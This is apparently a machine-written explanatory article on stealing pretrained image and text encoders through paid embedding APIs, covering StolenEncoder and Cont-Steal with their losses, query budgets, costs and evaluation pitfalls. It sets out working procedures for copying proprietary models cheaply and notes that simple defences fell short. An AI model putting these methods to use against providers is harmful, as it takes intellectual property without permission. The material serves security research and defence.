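# Stealing Pretrained Encoders Through Embedding APIs

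## What an embedding API reveals and what it means to copy an encoder

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers that other programs can use, called an embedding or a vector. Companies such as OpenAI, Cohere and Clarifai sell embeddings through an embedding API, which papers also call encoder-as-a-service or embedding-as-a-service (EaaS). A customer sends an input, the company runs it through its private encoder, and the customer pays a small fee for the resulting vector. Since 2022, researchers have shown that a customer who saves enough inputs and their vectors can steal the encoder, which means training a second encoder to return similar vectors, for tens to hundreds of dollars.

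Suppose a second-hand shop wants software that sorts photos of its stock into ten categories, such as mugs and lamps. It has 2,000 labelled photos, too few to train a good image network from scratch. So it sends each photo to an embedding API, stores the 2,000 vectors, and trains a small classifier to predict a category from a vector. To sort a new photo, the shop gets its vector from the API and passes it to the classifier. Sorting stock is the downstream task, and the small model is the downstream classifier. The shop could also use the same vectors for another task, such as spotting two listings of the same lamp, without changing the encoder.

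*StolenEncoder* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with older machine-learning services, where the company hosts the finished classifier and the customer gets only its prediction. An embedding API returns the output of the general-purpose encoder, the part that took the most data and computation to train. The shop also keeps paying for every photo it classifies, so it has a reason to want its own encoder.

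### Why an image and its altered version land close together

Most of the image encoders in this literature learned from unlabelled pictures by contrastive learning. The usual example is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) at Google introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. One training step takes a batch of N photos and makes two randomly altered copies of each by cropping, shifting the colours and blurring. A random change of this kind, which leaves the content recognisable, is an augmentation. The encoder *f* turns each of the 2N altered photos into a vector *h*, and a small extra network *g*, the projection head, turns *h* into another vector *z*. For two copies *i* and *j* of the same photo the loss is

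$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The temperature τ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The sum runs over the other 2N − 1 altered copies in the batch, including the partner *j*. Two photos give four altered copies. If *z* for one copy has similarity 0.9 with its partner and 0.1 with both copies of the other photo, then at τ = 0.5 the fraction is about 6.05/8.49 and the loss is 0.34. If all three similarities were equal, the loss would be log 3, or about 1.10.

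Gradient descent adjusts the weights of *f* and *g* to reduce the loss. An encoder that mapped every photo to the same vector would make partners perfectly similar, but the other terms in the sum would be just as large, so the loss would stay high. To do better, the network has to compute features that stay similar after cropping and recolouring but differ from photo to photo, and these tend to be features of the object. The colour shifts are surprisingly important. Chen and colleagues conjecture that most crops of a photo share a colour distribution, so without the shifts a network could match crops by colour alone.

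The loss pulls the *z* vectors together, but Chen and colleagues discard the projection head after training and keep *h*, because a linear classifier did better on *h* than on *z* by more than 10%. But *h* also retains more information about the alteration. When they trained small networks to identify, from the vector alone, which of four rotations an image had undergone, accuracy was 67.6% from *h* and 25.6% from *z*, where guessing gives 25%. The vectors that customers receive for a photo and its altered version are therefore close but not identical, and an attack that reuses one embedding for every altered version of a photo depends on how close they are.

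### A hidden state sold as a product

A hidden state, or activation, is a vector that a network computes on the way to its output. One example is the SimCLR vector *h*, which comes from the last stage of the image network, after a pooling step that averages over positions in the picture. In the common ResNet-50 design, *h* has 2,048 entries.

Text encoders work in much the same way. *Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training* (Neelakantan, Xu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built an early family of embedding models. OpenAI started from pretrained GPT language models, put a special marker at the end of each text, and used the last layer's hidden state at that marker as the embedding. It then trained the whole network contrastively, with neighbouring passages from the internet as matching pairs. The vectors had between 1,024 and 12,288 entries, depending on model size. *Causal2Vec*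 (2025) calls taking the embedding from the last position the most widely adopted method for models that read in one direction, since only that position can draw on the entire text. *Repurposing Language Models into Embedding Models* (2024) instead averages the last layer's hidden states over all positions.

A provider may then pass the pooled vector through a learned projection that changes its number of entries, and may normalise it, which means scaling it to length one. Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) report in *Can't Hide Behind the API* that OpenAI's and Cohere's vectors arrive normalised, though the researchers could only guess which networks produce them. After this processing, the customer still receives an internal vector from near the end of a network, so the attacks on encoders are relevant to services that let outsiders read a hosted language model's activations.

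An embedding also contains many more numbers than a classifier's output. If the shop had bought a finished classifier with ten categories, each query would return one label or at best ten scores, only nine of them independent because they sum to one. Cohere's embed-english-v3.0 returns 1,024 numbers per text, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large returns 3,072. Ten thousand queries would therefore yield ten thousand labels or a hundred thousand scores from the classifier, but about 10 to 31 million numbers from these embedding APIs.

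The raw count overstates the difference, since the entries of an embedding are not independent. OpenAI lets customers shorten its vectors with some loss of quality, which would make little sense if every entry mattered equally. Still, a copy learns more per example from richer outputs. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example of a BMW photo. A good classifier assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot", and the ratio between them carries information about similarity that the label alone leaves out. An embedding places the photo relative to every other photo, including on features that nobody has defined a category for. *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues, 2022) hypothesizes that this makes encoders easier to copy than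 classifiers, and *Can't Steal?* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) measured a gap in that direction.

### The copying procedure

The attacker begins by collecting unlabelled inputs, the surrogate dataset D. They send each input *x* to the API and store it with the vector f_t(*x*) that comes back, where f_t is the target encoder. Then they train a network of their own, the stolen encoder f_s, to minimise the average distance *d* between the two vectors:

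$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} d\big(f_t(x), f_s(x)\big)$$

Each step of gradient descent runs a batch of stored inputs through f_s, measures how far the resulting vectors are from the target's stored vectors, and adjusts the weights of f_s slightly to reduce that distance. Because the target's vectors are constants read from a file, the attacker can reuse the same pairs a hundred times without paying again. If the attacker instead sends newly augmented inputs to the API during training, as Dziedzic and colleagues allow, they pay for each new augmentation.

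Attackers commonly use the squared Euclidean distance or one minus the cosine similarity for *d*. When both vectors have length one, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 sim, so both measures pick the same copy as closest. If the two encoders return vectors of different sizes, the attacker adds a trainable linear layer to the copy. Tamber and colleagues did this to map the 768-entry vectors of BERT base, an openly available text encoder, to the 3,072 entries of OpenAI's vectors.

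Copying an encoder from its outputs is ordinary knowledge distillation, in which a "student" network learns from the outputs of a "teacher". Hinton and colleagues argued that what a network has learned is better thought of as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which another network can learn, than as a set of weights. In their test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the normal way, made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's output probabilities. When they removed every 3 from the student's training images, the student still classified 98.6% of the 3s in the test set correctly after a correction to a single bias term. A copy can thus gain abilities that its training inputs do not directly exercise, so even a narrow surrogate dataset may be dangerous. The methods most similar to copying embeddings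 are those such as FitNets, which, as *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) recounts, also train the student to match the teacher's hidden layers.

The papers use "stealing" to mean distilling an encoder without its owner's permission. Tamber and colleagues put the word in quotation marks when they ask whether distillation can steal an encoder. A company compressing its own encoder could run the same training script, and would find the task easier because it has access to every layer of the teacher.

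Work on copying encoders grew out of attacks on classifiers. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) set up simple models on Amazon's and BigML's paid services and copied them with between 650 and 4,013 queries. The copies matched the originals on every input they tested. With only labels and no confidence scores, they could still make close copies, but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

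### What the attacker has to work with

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker can see and do. In the encoder papers, the attacker has black-box access, meaning they can only choose inputs and read the returned vectors. They do not know the target's architecture or training data. They also have a limited budget, measured in inputs sent or money spent. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026), a survey of attacks on machine-learning systems, similarly defines model extraction as replicating a proprietary model through a limited number of queries.

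Some experiments relax these conditions. Liu and colleagues and Sha and colleagues both test an easy case, in which the surrogate images come from the target's own training set, and a harder one, in which they come from elsewhere. Tamber and colleagues object that earlier work on text encoders assumed full knowledge of the target's architecture and training data, which a customer of a real API would lack. Customers usually know something about the target, though. Tamber and colleagues used the published tokenizer for Cohere's model (the program that cuts text into pieces), the 512-token input limit and the size of the vectors to infer that the model was probably a variant of BERT large.

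The attacker ends up with a functional copy, a model that behaves like the target but has different weights. Recovering the exact weights is a separate goal, and Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, explain why input-output access isn't enough to achieve it for a large class of networks. In a ReLU network, each neuron outputs max(0, *a*) for its weighted input *a*. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones doesn't change the network's outputs. For example, 3·max(0, 2*x*) equals 1.5·max(0, 4*x*) for every *x*. Reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change the outputs either. Many sets of weights therefore produce identical behaviour, and an attacker cannot determine which set the target uses, however many queries they make.

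The next best goal is a network that matches the target on every possible input. Jagielski and colleagues achieved this for two-layer networks, given very precise outputs. They also proved that, when input features take *p* possible values, copying some two-layer networks of width 3*k* this way requires on the order of *p*ᵏ queries, which is about 10²⁴ for 8-bit pixels and *k* = 10. Attacks on encoders seek only a copy that produces similar vectors on the sort of input that customers send. The copy can have a different architecture and far fewer weights, and its behavior on inputs unlike anything in the surrogate dataset is unknown.

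### Accuracy and agreement

To find out how good a copy is, researchers usually build the same kind of downstream classifier twice, once on the target's vectors and once on the copy's, with the same labelled data and with both encoders frozen. Target accuracy is the share of test inputs that the first classifier labels correctly, and stolen accuracy is the same share for the classifier built on the stolen encoder. Agreement is the share on which the two classifiers give the same answer, right or wrong. With *g*_t and *g*_s for the two classifiers and *y*ᵢ for the true label of the *i*-th of *n* test inputs:

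$$\mathrm{TA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \mathbb{1}[g_t(f_t(x_i)) = y_i], \qquad \mathrm{SA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \mathbb{1}[g_s(f_s(x_i)) = y_i]$$

$$\mathrm{Agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \mathbb{1}[g_t(f_t(x_i)) = g_s(f_s(x_i))]$$

(For search, where the output is a ranked list, Tamber and colleagues score the rankings instead.)

Equal accuracy does not imply high agreement. Take ten invented test photos from the shop, five of mugs (M) and five of lamps (L), and two different stolen encoders, A and B:

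| Photo | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | M | M | M | M | M | L | L | L | L | L |
| Classifier on target | L | L | M | M | M | L | L | L | L | L |
| Classifier on copy A | L | L | M | M | M | L | L | L | L | L |
| Classifier on copy B | M | M | M | M | M | L | L | L | M | M |

All three classifiers get eight of the ten photos right, so target accuracy and both stolen accuracies are 80%. Copy A agrees with the target on all ten photos. Copy B agrees on six, because it misclassifies photos 9 and 10 instead of 1 and 2.

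The two accuracies only set limits on agreement, which must lie between TA + SA − 1 and 1 − |TA − SA|. If both accuracies are 98%, agreement is at least 96%, but if both are 60%, it could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. When a stolen encoder is more accurate than its target, as sometimes happens, the upper limit is below 100%, so the two must disagree on some inputs. In practice, accuracy and agreement tend to rise and fall together. Sha and colleagues plotted them against each other across their attacks and fitted a line on which accuracy is 0.940 times agreement. This suggests that cases like copy B are uncommon among the small image encoders they tested, though the slope of the line doesn't measure how far individual points fall from it.

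Which measure matters depends on what the attacker wants. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish theft, where the attacker wants a working model without paying to develop it, from reconnaissance, where the attacker uses the copy to prepare an attack on the original. For the shop, copy B is as good as copy A. But copy A is much more useful for crafting a photo that fools the target's classifier when the attacker can practise only on a copy, because it shares the target's mistakes.

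## StolenEncoder: copying CLIP and Clarifai's paid encoder with one query per image

Liu and colleagues posted StolenEncoder in January 2022 and presented it that year at CCS, a computer-security conference. They describe it as the first attack to steal pretrained image encoders. They tested it on small encoders they had trained themselves and on three real ones: an encoder Google had trained on the ImageNet photo collection, OpenAI's CLIP, and the General Embedding encoder that Clarifai sold through a paid API. The prices and accuracies they report are for encoders from 2022 or earlier, and other researchers have since published stronger attacks. StolenEncoder is still a common point of comparison, and Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025) call it pioneering in *BESA*.

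### From 101 queries per image to one

The attacker wants a copy f_s that returns the target's vectors even on images the copy wasn't trained on. Liu and colleagues start from the matching loss of the previous section, the average distance between f_t(*x*) and f_s(*x*), which they call L₁. Computing it takes one query per image. But a surrogate dataset of 2,500 images constrains the copy at only 2,500 points. Because the copy has millions of weights, it can reproduce all the stored vectors almost exactly and still return a quite different vector for a new image.

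The usual remedy for too few training images is augmentation. Write A(*x*) for a randomly altered version of *x*. The attacker could require the two encoders to agree on the altered images too:

$$\mathcal{L}_2' = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} d\big(f_t(A(x)), f_s(A(x))\big)$$

The attacker would then train the copy on L₁ + λL₂′, where λ sets the weight of the second term. Each epoch, or pass through the surrogate dataset, uses a new random alteration of every image, and the attacker has to pay for the vector of each altered image. L₁ needs |D| queries and L₂′ needs another |D| in each of *e* epochs, so the total is (*e* + 1)|D|. For 2,500 images and 100 epochs, that is 252,500 queries, or 101 per image.

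Liu and colleagues avoid the extra queries by replacing the target's vector for the altered image with its vector for the original:

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} d\big(f_t(x), f_s(A(x))\big)$$

The attacker has already stored f_t(*x*) for each image. In each training step, they make one altered version of every image in the batch, run the original and the altered version through the copy, and compare both outputs with the stored vector. They never send altered images to the API, so training with the final loss, L₁ + λL₂, takes only |D| queries however long it lasts.

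The substitution works if f_t(A(*x*)) is close to f_t(*x*), and the triangle inequality shows how close it has to be. If *d* is the ordinary Euclidean distance, then for every image

$$d\big(f_t(A(x)), f_s(A(x))\big) \le d\big(f_t(A(x)), f_t(x)\big) + d\big(f_t(x), f_s(A(x))\big)$$

The left side is the error that L₂′ would have measured, and the last term is what L₂ measures. The middle term is the target's drift, the distance between its vectors for the original and altered images. If the attacker drives L₂ to zero, the remaining error on the altered training images is at most this drift.

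In an invented example with two-entry vectors, the target encoder returns (0.60, 0.80) for a photo of a mug and (0.62, 0.78) for its mirror image, a drift of about 0.03. Early in training, the copy returns (0.50, 0.87) for the mirror image. The distance is 0.15 under L₂′ and 0.12 under L₂. Under either loss, the copy has to raise its first entry and lower its second, so a training step moves it in nearly the same direction. The difference starts to matter late in training, when the copy's error has shrunk to about the size of the drift. L₂ then pulls every altered version of the mug towards a single vector, although the target gives them slightly different vectors.

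It is reasonable to expect an encoder trained like SimCLR to produce similar vectors for altered versions of a photo, because SimCLR's loss pulls those vectors together. There is less reason to expect this of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. According to the paper that introduced CLIP, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), a random square crop was the only augmentation. That training does not push the encoder to produce the same vector when a red mug is recoloured blue, and captions that mention colour favour different vectors. A later attack, RDA, starts from the objection that altered images do not map to the same vector.

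### How much the API's answers add

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of this loss on an encoder pretrained on CIFAR10, a set of small photos of animals and vehicles. They used 2,500 surrogate images, 5% of the number in CIFAR10's training set, and scored the results on GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign images. The prices here are based on the rate they paid Clarifai, $3.20 per 1,000 queries.

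| How the attacker trains an encoder on 2,500 images | Queries | Price of queries | Accuracy on GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match stored vectors, with augmentation (L₁ + λL₂) | 2,500 | $8 | 79.17% |
| Query every altered image (L₁ + λL₂′) | 252,500 | $808 | 79.11% |
| Match stored vectors, without augmentation (L₁) | 2,500 | $8 | 51.50% |
| Pretrain on the same images, without the API | 0 | $0 | 71.40% |

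Reusing the stored vectors did not meaningfully reduce accuracy. The difference between 79.17% and 79.11% is about eight of GTSRB's 12,630 test images. The assumption of small drift was good enough, at least for this encoder and task.

Pretraining an encoder on the same 2,500 images without using the API gave 71.40% accuracy on traffic signs. Adding the target's vectors raised this by 7.77 points, which removed about 27% of the remaining errors. Using all 2,500 vectors without augmentation gave an accuracy 19.9 points lower than pretraining without the API. Most of the stolen encoder's accuracy on traffic signs was therefore available from the images and augmentations alone, so a stolen encoder that nearly matches its target's accuracy did not necessarily get that accuracy from the target.

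The API's answers were unlikely to help much in this setting, though. An encoder trained on animals and vehicles learns little that is useful for traffic signs. Its owner had also used only 20 times as many images as the attacker, whereas CLIP's owner had used 400 million image-caption pairs. An encoder pretrained on a hundred thousand images is unlikely to come close to CLIP on difficult photos, so the API's answers probably add much more when the target is CLIP. Measuring how much more would require running the same no-query comparison for CLIP.

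The drop to 51.50% without augmentation is also partly due to having so few images. In independent work the same year, Dziedzic and colleagues trained a copy of their own CIFAR10 encoder on 9,000 queries, using plain squared error and no augmentation. The copy reached 75.5% on CIFAR10, against 79.0% for the target. They had nearly four times as many images, drawn from the same source as the target's training data, and tested on a task closer to that data. Augmentation seems to substitute for surrogate images, so it matters most to an attacker who has few of them or can't get the right kind.

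### Surrogate images, architecture and distance

Liu and colleagues also varied the source of the surrogate images, the architecture of the copy and the distance *d*. Their results on the real encoders show that an attacker doesn't need to match the target's training data or architecture. OpenAI never released the 400 million image-text pairs used to train CLIP, and Clarifai kept both its training data and its network private, yet the copies of both encoders performed nearly as well as the originals on the four test tasks.

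Other experiments had similar results. *Refine, Discriminate and Align* (2023), which proposes RDA, used a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, to copy two larger ResNet-50 encoders, and the copies performed comparably across several tasks. To copy a CIFAR10 encoder, it used surrogate images from Tiny ImageNet, a different dataset.

The choice of distance can substantially affect the copy's accuracy. In tests of the RDA attack with different loss functions, cosine similarity gave an average accuracy of 72.54% over seven downstream tasks, and squared error gave 61.00%. On traffic signs, the accuracies were 55.53% and 32.79%. For vectors of length one, the two measures rank copies identically, as the previous section explained. When the API returns vectors of varying length, squared error also trains the copy to match those lengths, which a downstream classifier may not need. An attacker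 can try several distances on the same stored vectors, which takes more computing time but no further queries.

### The ImageNet encoder, CLIP and Clarifai

Google trained its SimCLR ImageNet encoder on about 1.3 million photos. Liu and colleagues report that classifiers built on their copy had similar accuracy to those built on the original.

StolenEncoder used 113,000 surrogate images to copy CLIP, less than 0.03% of the number of image-text pairs CLIP was trained on. Training the copy took 53.9 hours on one GPU. Across the four downstream tasks, the copy's accuracy was between 93% and 101% of CLIP's. The embeddings would have cost $361.60 at Clarifai's price, but the researchers could run CLIP themselves without paying because OpenAI had published its weights.

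Liu and colleagues compare the 53.9 hours with 255,744 GPU-hours for pretraining CLIP, which suggests that copying took about 4,700 times less GPU time. The larger figure is correct but seems to be for a different CLIP model from the one they copied. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports that the largest CLIP ResNet trained for 18 days on 592 GPUs, or 255,744 GPU-hours, and used about 64 times the compute of the smallest. The encoder that Liu and colleagues copied takes 224-pixel images and returns 1,024 numbers, which matches the smallest ResNet. If GPU time is proportional to compute, pretraining that model took roughly 4,000 GPU-hours, about 74 times as long as copying it. This estimate is rough because the two teams may have used different GPUs. The saving in GPU time is still large, and the saving in data is far larger, but the comparison with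 255,744 hours overstates the saving in GPU time by a factor of about 60.

Clarifai's encoder was the only one of the three that the researchers could reach solely through a paid API. They sent 5,000 images, and the copy's accuracy was between 95% and 102% of the target's. At $3.20 per 1,000 queries, the vectors cost

$$5{,}000 \times \frac{\$3.20}{1{,}000} = \$16$$

Measuring the accuracy of Clarifai's encoder cost far more than copying the encoder. To build a downstream classifier on Clarifai's vectors, the researchers had to buy a vector for every training and test image in all four tasks. The costs below are rounded to the nearest ten cents.

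| Downstream task | Training and test images | Cost of embedding them |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 70,000 | $224.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 70,000 | $224.00 |
| SVHN (house numbers from street photos) | 99,289 | $317.70 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 51,839 | $165.90 |
| All four | 291,128 | $931.60 |

An attacker who has paid $16 for a copy can embed the same 291,128 images at home for the price of some electricity. Embedding them through Clarifai would have cost $931.60, but that is not part of the cost of the attack. The financial motive to steal the encoder depends on how many images a customer has. The second-hand shop with 2,000 photos would pay Clarifai $6.40 to embed them all, which is less than the cost of stealing the encoder. A customer with more than 5,000 images would save on fees, and one with millions would save thousands of dollars, provided the copy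 is good enough for their task.

Liu and colleagues also tried rounding, truncating and poisoning the returned vectors, and concluded that these defences were not enough.

### How much the four tasks can tell

The copy keeps 93% to 102% of its target's accuracy, but this figure depends on how good an encoder the downstream tasks require, and at least two of the four can be done well with a weak one.

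Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) introduced the clothing task in *Fashion-MNIST* as a harder replacement for the handwritten digits of MNIST. Both datasets contain 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images in ten categories. They also trained a range of older classifiers directly on the images as baselines. The best support vector machine, a method that predates deep learning, reached 97.8% on digits and 89.7% on clothing without a pretrained encoder. A target encoder in *Refine, Discriminate and Align*, pretrained on 105,000 photos, reached 96.84% on digits and 90.08% on clothing. If a classifier without an encoder does about as well as one with the target encoder, almost any stolen encoder will seem to have kept the target's abilities on these datasets.

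That paper also checks StolenEncoder directly by re-running it as a rival to its own attack. In this test, StolenEncoder copied a CIFAR10 encoder with 2,500 queries, and the copy was scored on seven tasks instead of four. The table gives the stolen encoder's accuracy as a percentage of the target's, next to the same figure for a simpler baseline attack that Sha and colleagues used.

| Downstream task | StolenEncoder | Simpler baseline |
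|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 98.76 | 96.16 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 95.91 | 94.52 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 92.01 | 68.26 |
| CIFAR10 (animals and vehicles) | 79.03 | 63.36 |
| STL10 (similar objects, larger photos) | 76.29 | 60.25 |
| CIFAR100 (100 kinds of object) | 68.78 | 45.40 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 63.70 | 20.34 |

The baseline's copy was poor, with a fifth of the target's accuracy on traffic signs and less than half on CIFAR100, yet it still scored 96% on digits. Tests on digits and clothing therefore don't distinguish a good copy from a bad one. StolenEncoder did clearly better than the baseline on tasks with room for improvement, but on natural photos it fell 21 to 31% short of the target. Querying with 25,000 images instead of 2,500 raised StolenEncoder's accuracy on CIFAR10 only from 71.98% to 76.23%, compared with about 91% for the target.

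The traffic-sign dataset, GTSRB, weakens the charge that Liu and colleagues chose easy tasks, because it was one of their four and the hardest of all seven in the re-run. In the re-run, accuracy on traffic signs was only 61.76% with the target encoder and about 39% with the StolenEncoder copy, whereas Liu and colleagues reported 79.17% for a copy made with the same number of queries. Different targets, surrogate images and downstream classifiers could all contribute to the gap, as could weaker tuning, since researchers have less reason to tune a competitor's method than their own. The re-run is therefore better evidence about which tasks are hard to copy than about how well StolenEncoder performs at its best.

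Evidence also suggests that an attacker can copy an encoder's performance on natural photos. With 9,000 queries and a better loss than squared error, Dziedzic and colleagues trained a copy that scored 76.9% on CIFAR10, against 79.0% for the target, and 67.1% on STL10, against 67.9%. However, their target was weaker than the one in the re-run, so there was less to copy. The queries also came from CIFAR10's test set, which has only 10,000 images, so the CIFAR10 score may partly reflect images the copy had trained on. The STL10 score does not have this problem, but STL10 shows nearly the same kinds of object as CIFAR10. These results suggest that a few thousand queries can be enough on photos like those the attacker sent, but performance on other kinds of images is much less certain.

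A ratio of 102% means that the copy scored higher than its target, so the ratio does not measure how much of the encoder an attacker has taken. *Refine, Discriminate and Align* reports a more extreme example from its own attack, in which the copy scored 70.67% on house numbers and the target scored 61.85%, a ratio of 114%. The paper suggests that the target did worse on unfamiliar images because it had fitted its pretraining photos more tightly than the copy had. Whatever the cause, the two classifiers must have disagreed on at least 8.8% of the test images. An attacker who only wants a working encoder would be pleased with the higher score, but the disagreement is a sign of imperfect imitation.

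### What a harder test would need

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP and the ImageNet encoder were already public. The results are still valid as simulations because the attack used only the vectors. But no one had a commercial reason to steal either encoder, and the evidence about a truly private one comes only from the Clarifai experiment, which used 5,000 queries and four tasks.

The CLIP experiment also left out CLIP's best-known ability, classifying images without labelled photos or a trained classifier. CLIP has a text encoder as well as an image encoder, and OpenAI trained the two together so that a photo and its caption get similar vectors. To sort photos into mugs and lamps, a user embeds "a photo of a mug" and "a photo of a lamp" and, for each photo, picks the caption whose vector has the higher cosine similarity with the photo's. OpenAI's best CLIP model classified 76.2%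 of ImageNet photos correctly this way.

Matching photos with captions is a stricter test of a copy than any of the four tasks. A new classifier trained on the copy's vectors can adapt to the copy's errors. For example, if the copy applied the same rotation to every vector, a linear classifier could learn from the rotated vectors without losing accuracy. The caption vectors are fixed, so the copy has to place each photo correctly relative to them, and small errors matter. CLIP multiplies its similarities by a learned factor of up to 100 before turning them into probabilities. At that maximum, an error of 0.02 in one similarity changes the odds between two captions by a factor of about seven. Liu and colleagues did not test whether their copy still works with CLIP's text encoder.

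A harder test would also use tasks on which the target does much better than an encoder that anyone could train without it. CLIP's developers evaluated it on more than 30 datasets, including breeds of pet, types of food and models of aircraft, and Chen and colleagues judged SimCLR by its accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. For each task, the researchers would pretrain an encoder on the surrogate images without any queries, as Liu and colleagues did for CIFAR10, and record its accuracy *B*. The share of the target's advantage that the attacker obtained is then

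$$\frac{\mathrm{SA} - B}{\mathrm{TA} - B}$$

If the target scores 80%, the copy 72% and the no-query encoder 60%, the usual ratio of copy to target accuracy is 90%, but the attacker has gained only 12 of the 20 points between the no-query encoder and the target, or 60%. On a task where the no-query encoder matches the target's accuracy, this second formula divides by zero, which is a good reason to drop the task. Researchers would also need to report how often the copy's and target's predictions agree, since equal accuracy doesn't guarantee agreement, and to keep the images they query separate from the images they test on.

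Such a test costs more on a paid API. Embedding all 1.3 million ImageNet photos at Clarifai's 2022 price would have cost about $4,160, not including the cost of copying the encoder. Embedding 100 photos from each category would have cost $320, about a third of what Liu and colleagues needed for their four tasks.

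## Cont-Steal: training the copy with a contrastive loss

In 2022 Sha and colleagues posted an attack called Cont-Steal, and a revised version appeared at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, in 2023. They first measured how much an attacker gains from different kinds of API output. Their queries were photos of house numbers, which were unrelated to the target's task. A copy trained on embeddings agreed with the target on 50.7% of test images, while a copy trained on the labels that a finished classifier returned for the same photos agreed on only 19.2%.

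### Labels, scores and embeddings as a source for copying

The first version of the paper describes this comparison in more detail. Sha and colleagues trained several small ResNet-18 encoders on CIFAR10 and added a linear layer to each to make a ten-category classifier. One attacker sees only the classifier's label for each query and trains a whole classifier to predict it. Another sees the classifier's scores for all ten categories and trains a classifier to match them. A third sees the encoder's embedding, trains a copy of the encoder to match it by minimizing squared error, and then trains a linear layer on top of the copy. Like SimCLR, the BYOL and SimSiam methods in the table pretrain an encoder on unlabelled images, but they don't use non-matching pairs.

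| Target's training method | Images the attacker sends | Agreement from labels | From scores | From embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | CIFAR10, the target's own training images | 0.708 | 0.724 | 0.779 |
| BYOL | CIFAR100 | 0.469 | 0.623 | 0.688 |
| SimSiam | Web photos of CIFAR10's ten categories | 0.507 | 0.549 | 0.545 |

When the attacker's photos resemble the target's training data, embeddings are only slightly better than labels, and for the SimSiam target they are no better than scores. Embeddings help much more when the photos differ from that data. For the SimCLR target, switching from CIFAR10 to STL10 photos reduced agreement from 0.708 to 0.152 with labels, but only from 0.779 to 0.609 with embeddings.

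There is a simple reason to expect this. A label from a ten-category classifier carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information. If the classifier knows only animals and vehicles and the attacker sends a house number, it still has to answer "ship" or "frog", and the attacker learns very little from that. The embedding of the same photo records whatever edges, colours and shapes the encoder responds to, and the copy can learn those from almost any picture. (This explains the house numbers better than it explains STL10, which shows nearly the same kinds of object as CIFAR10. Something else, perhaps the size of the image set, must have contributed to that collapse.)

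The comparison is also a little unfair to the attacker who sees labels, because only the attacker who sees embeddings gets to fit a new linear layer on the task's labelled training photos. Dziedzic and colleagues removed this difference in their own version of the experiment. They replaced the last layer of a copy trained on labels with a new one fitted on labelled data for each task. This raised its accuracy on CIFAR10 only from 65.6% to 66.9%, while a copy trained on embeddings scored 75.5%. On STL10 the scores were 56.0% from labels and 64.6% from embeddings, and on house numbers 38.1% and 69.6%. So embeddings do give an advantage, and it is largest on the task least like the one the classifier was built for.

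### The loss, term by term

The attack that Sha and colleagues call conventional trains the copy by regression, reducing the squared error between its vector and the target's for each image separately. If the copy's vector for a mug is slightly off, the loss is the same whether the error moves it towards the vectors for lamps or into empty space, though only the first error is likely to confuse a classifier.

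Cont-Steal borrows the contrastive loss that SimCLR uses for pretraining. In each training step the attacker takes a batch of *N* photos and makes two randomly altered versions of each. They send one version to the API, which returns the target's vector *t*, and run the other through the copy to get *s*. The loss for photo *i* is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(s_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{\mathrm{sim}(s_i,t_k)/\tau} + \sum_{k \neq i} e^{\mathrm{sim}(s_i,s_k)/\tau}}$$

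As before, sim is cosine similarity and τ is the temperature. The numerator contains the positive pair, the copy's and the target's vectors for the same photo, and the loss falls as they become more similar. The first sum in the denominator runs over the target's vectors for the whole batch. It includes the positive pair, which keeps the fraction below one. Its other *N* − 1 terms are negatives, which train the copy not to place photo *i* where the target places photo *k*. The second sum adds *N* − 1 more negatives, the copy's own vectors for the other photos, which train the copy to keep its outputs apart. Sha and colleagues describe the negatives as anchors that help to locate each vector relative to the others.

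Suppose a batch consists of the second-hand shop's photos of a mug, a lamp and a clock. The similarities below are invented, and each row is for one of the copy's vectors.

| Copy's vector for | Target's mug | Target's lamp | Target's clock | Copy's mug | Copy's lamp | Copy's clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | – | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Lamp | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 | – | 0.3 |
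| Clock | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | – |

With τ = 0.5, each similarity doubles before it enters the exponential. The loss for the mug is

$$-\log \frac{e^{1.2}}{(e^{1.2}+e^{0.8}+e^{0.2})+(e^{1.4}+e^{0.4})} = -\log \frac{3.32}{6.77+5.55} = 1.31$$

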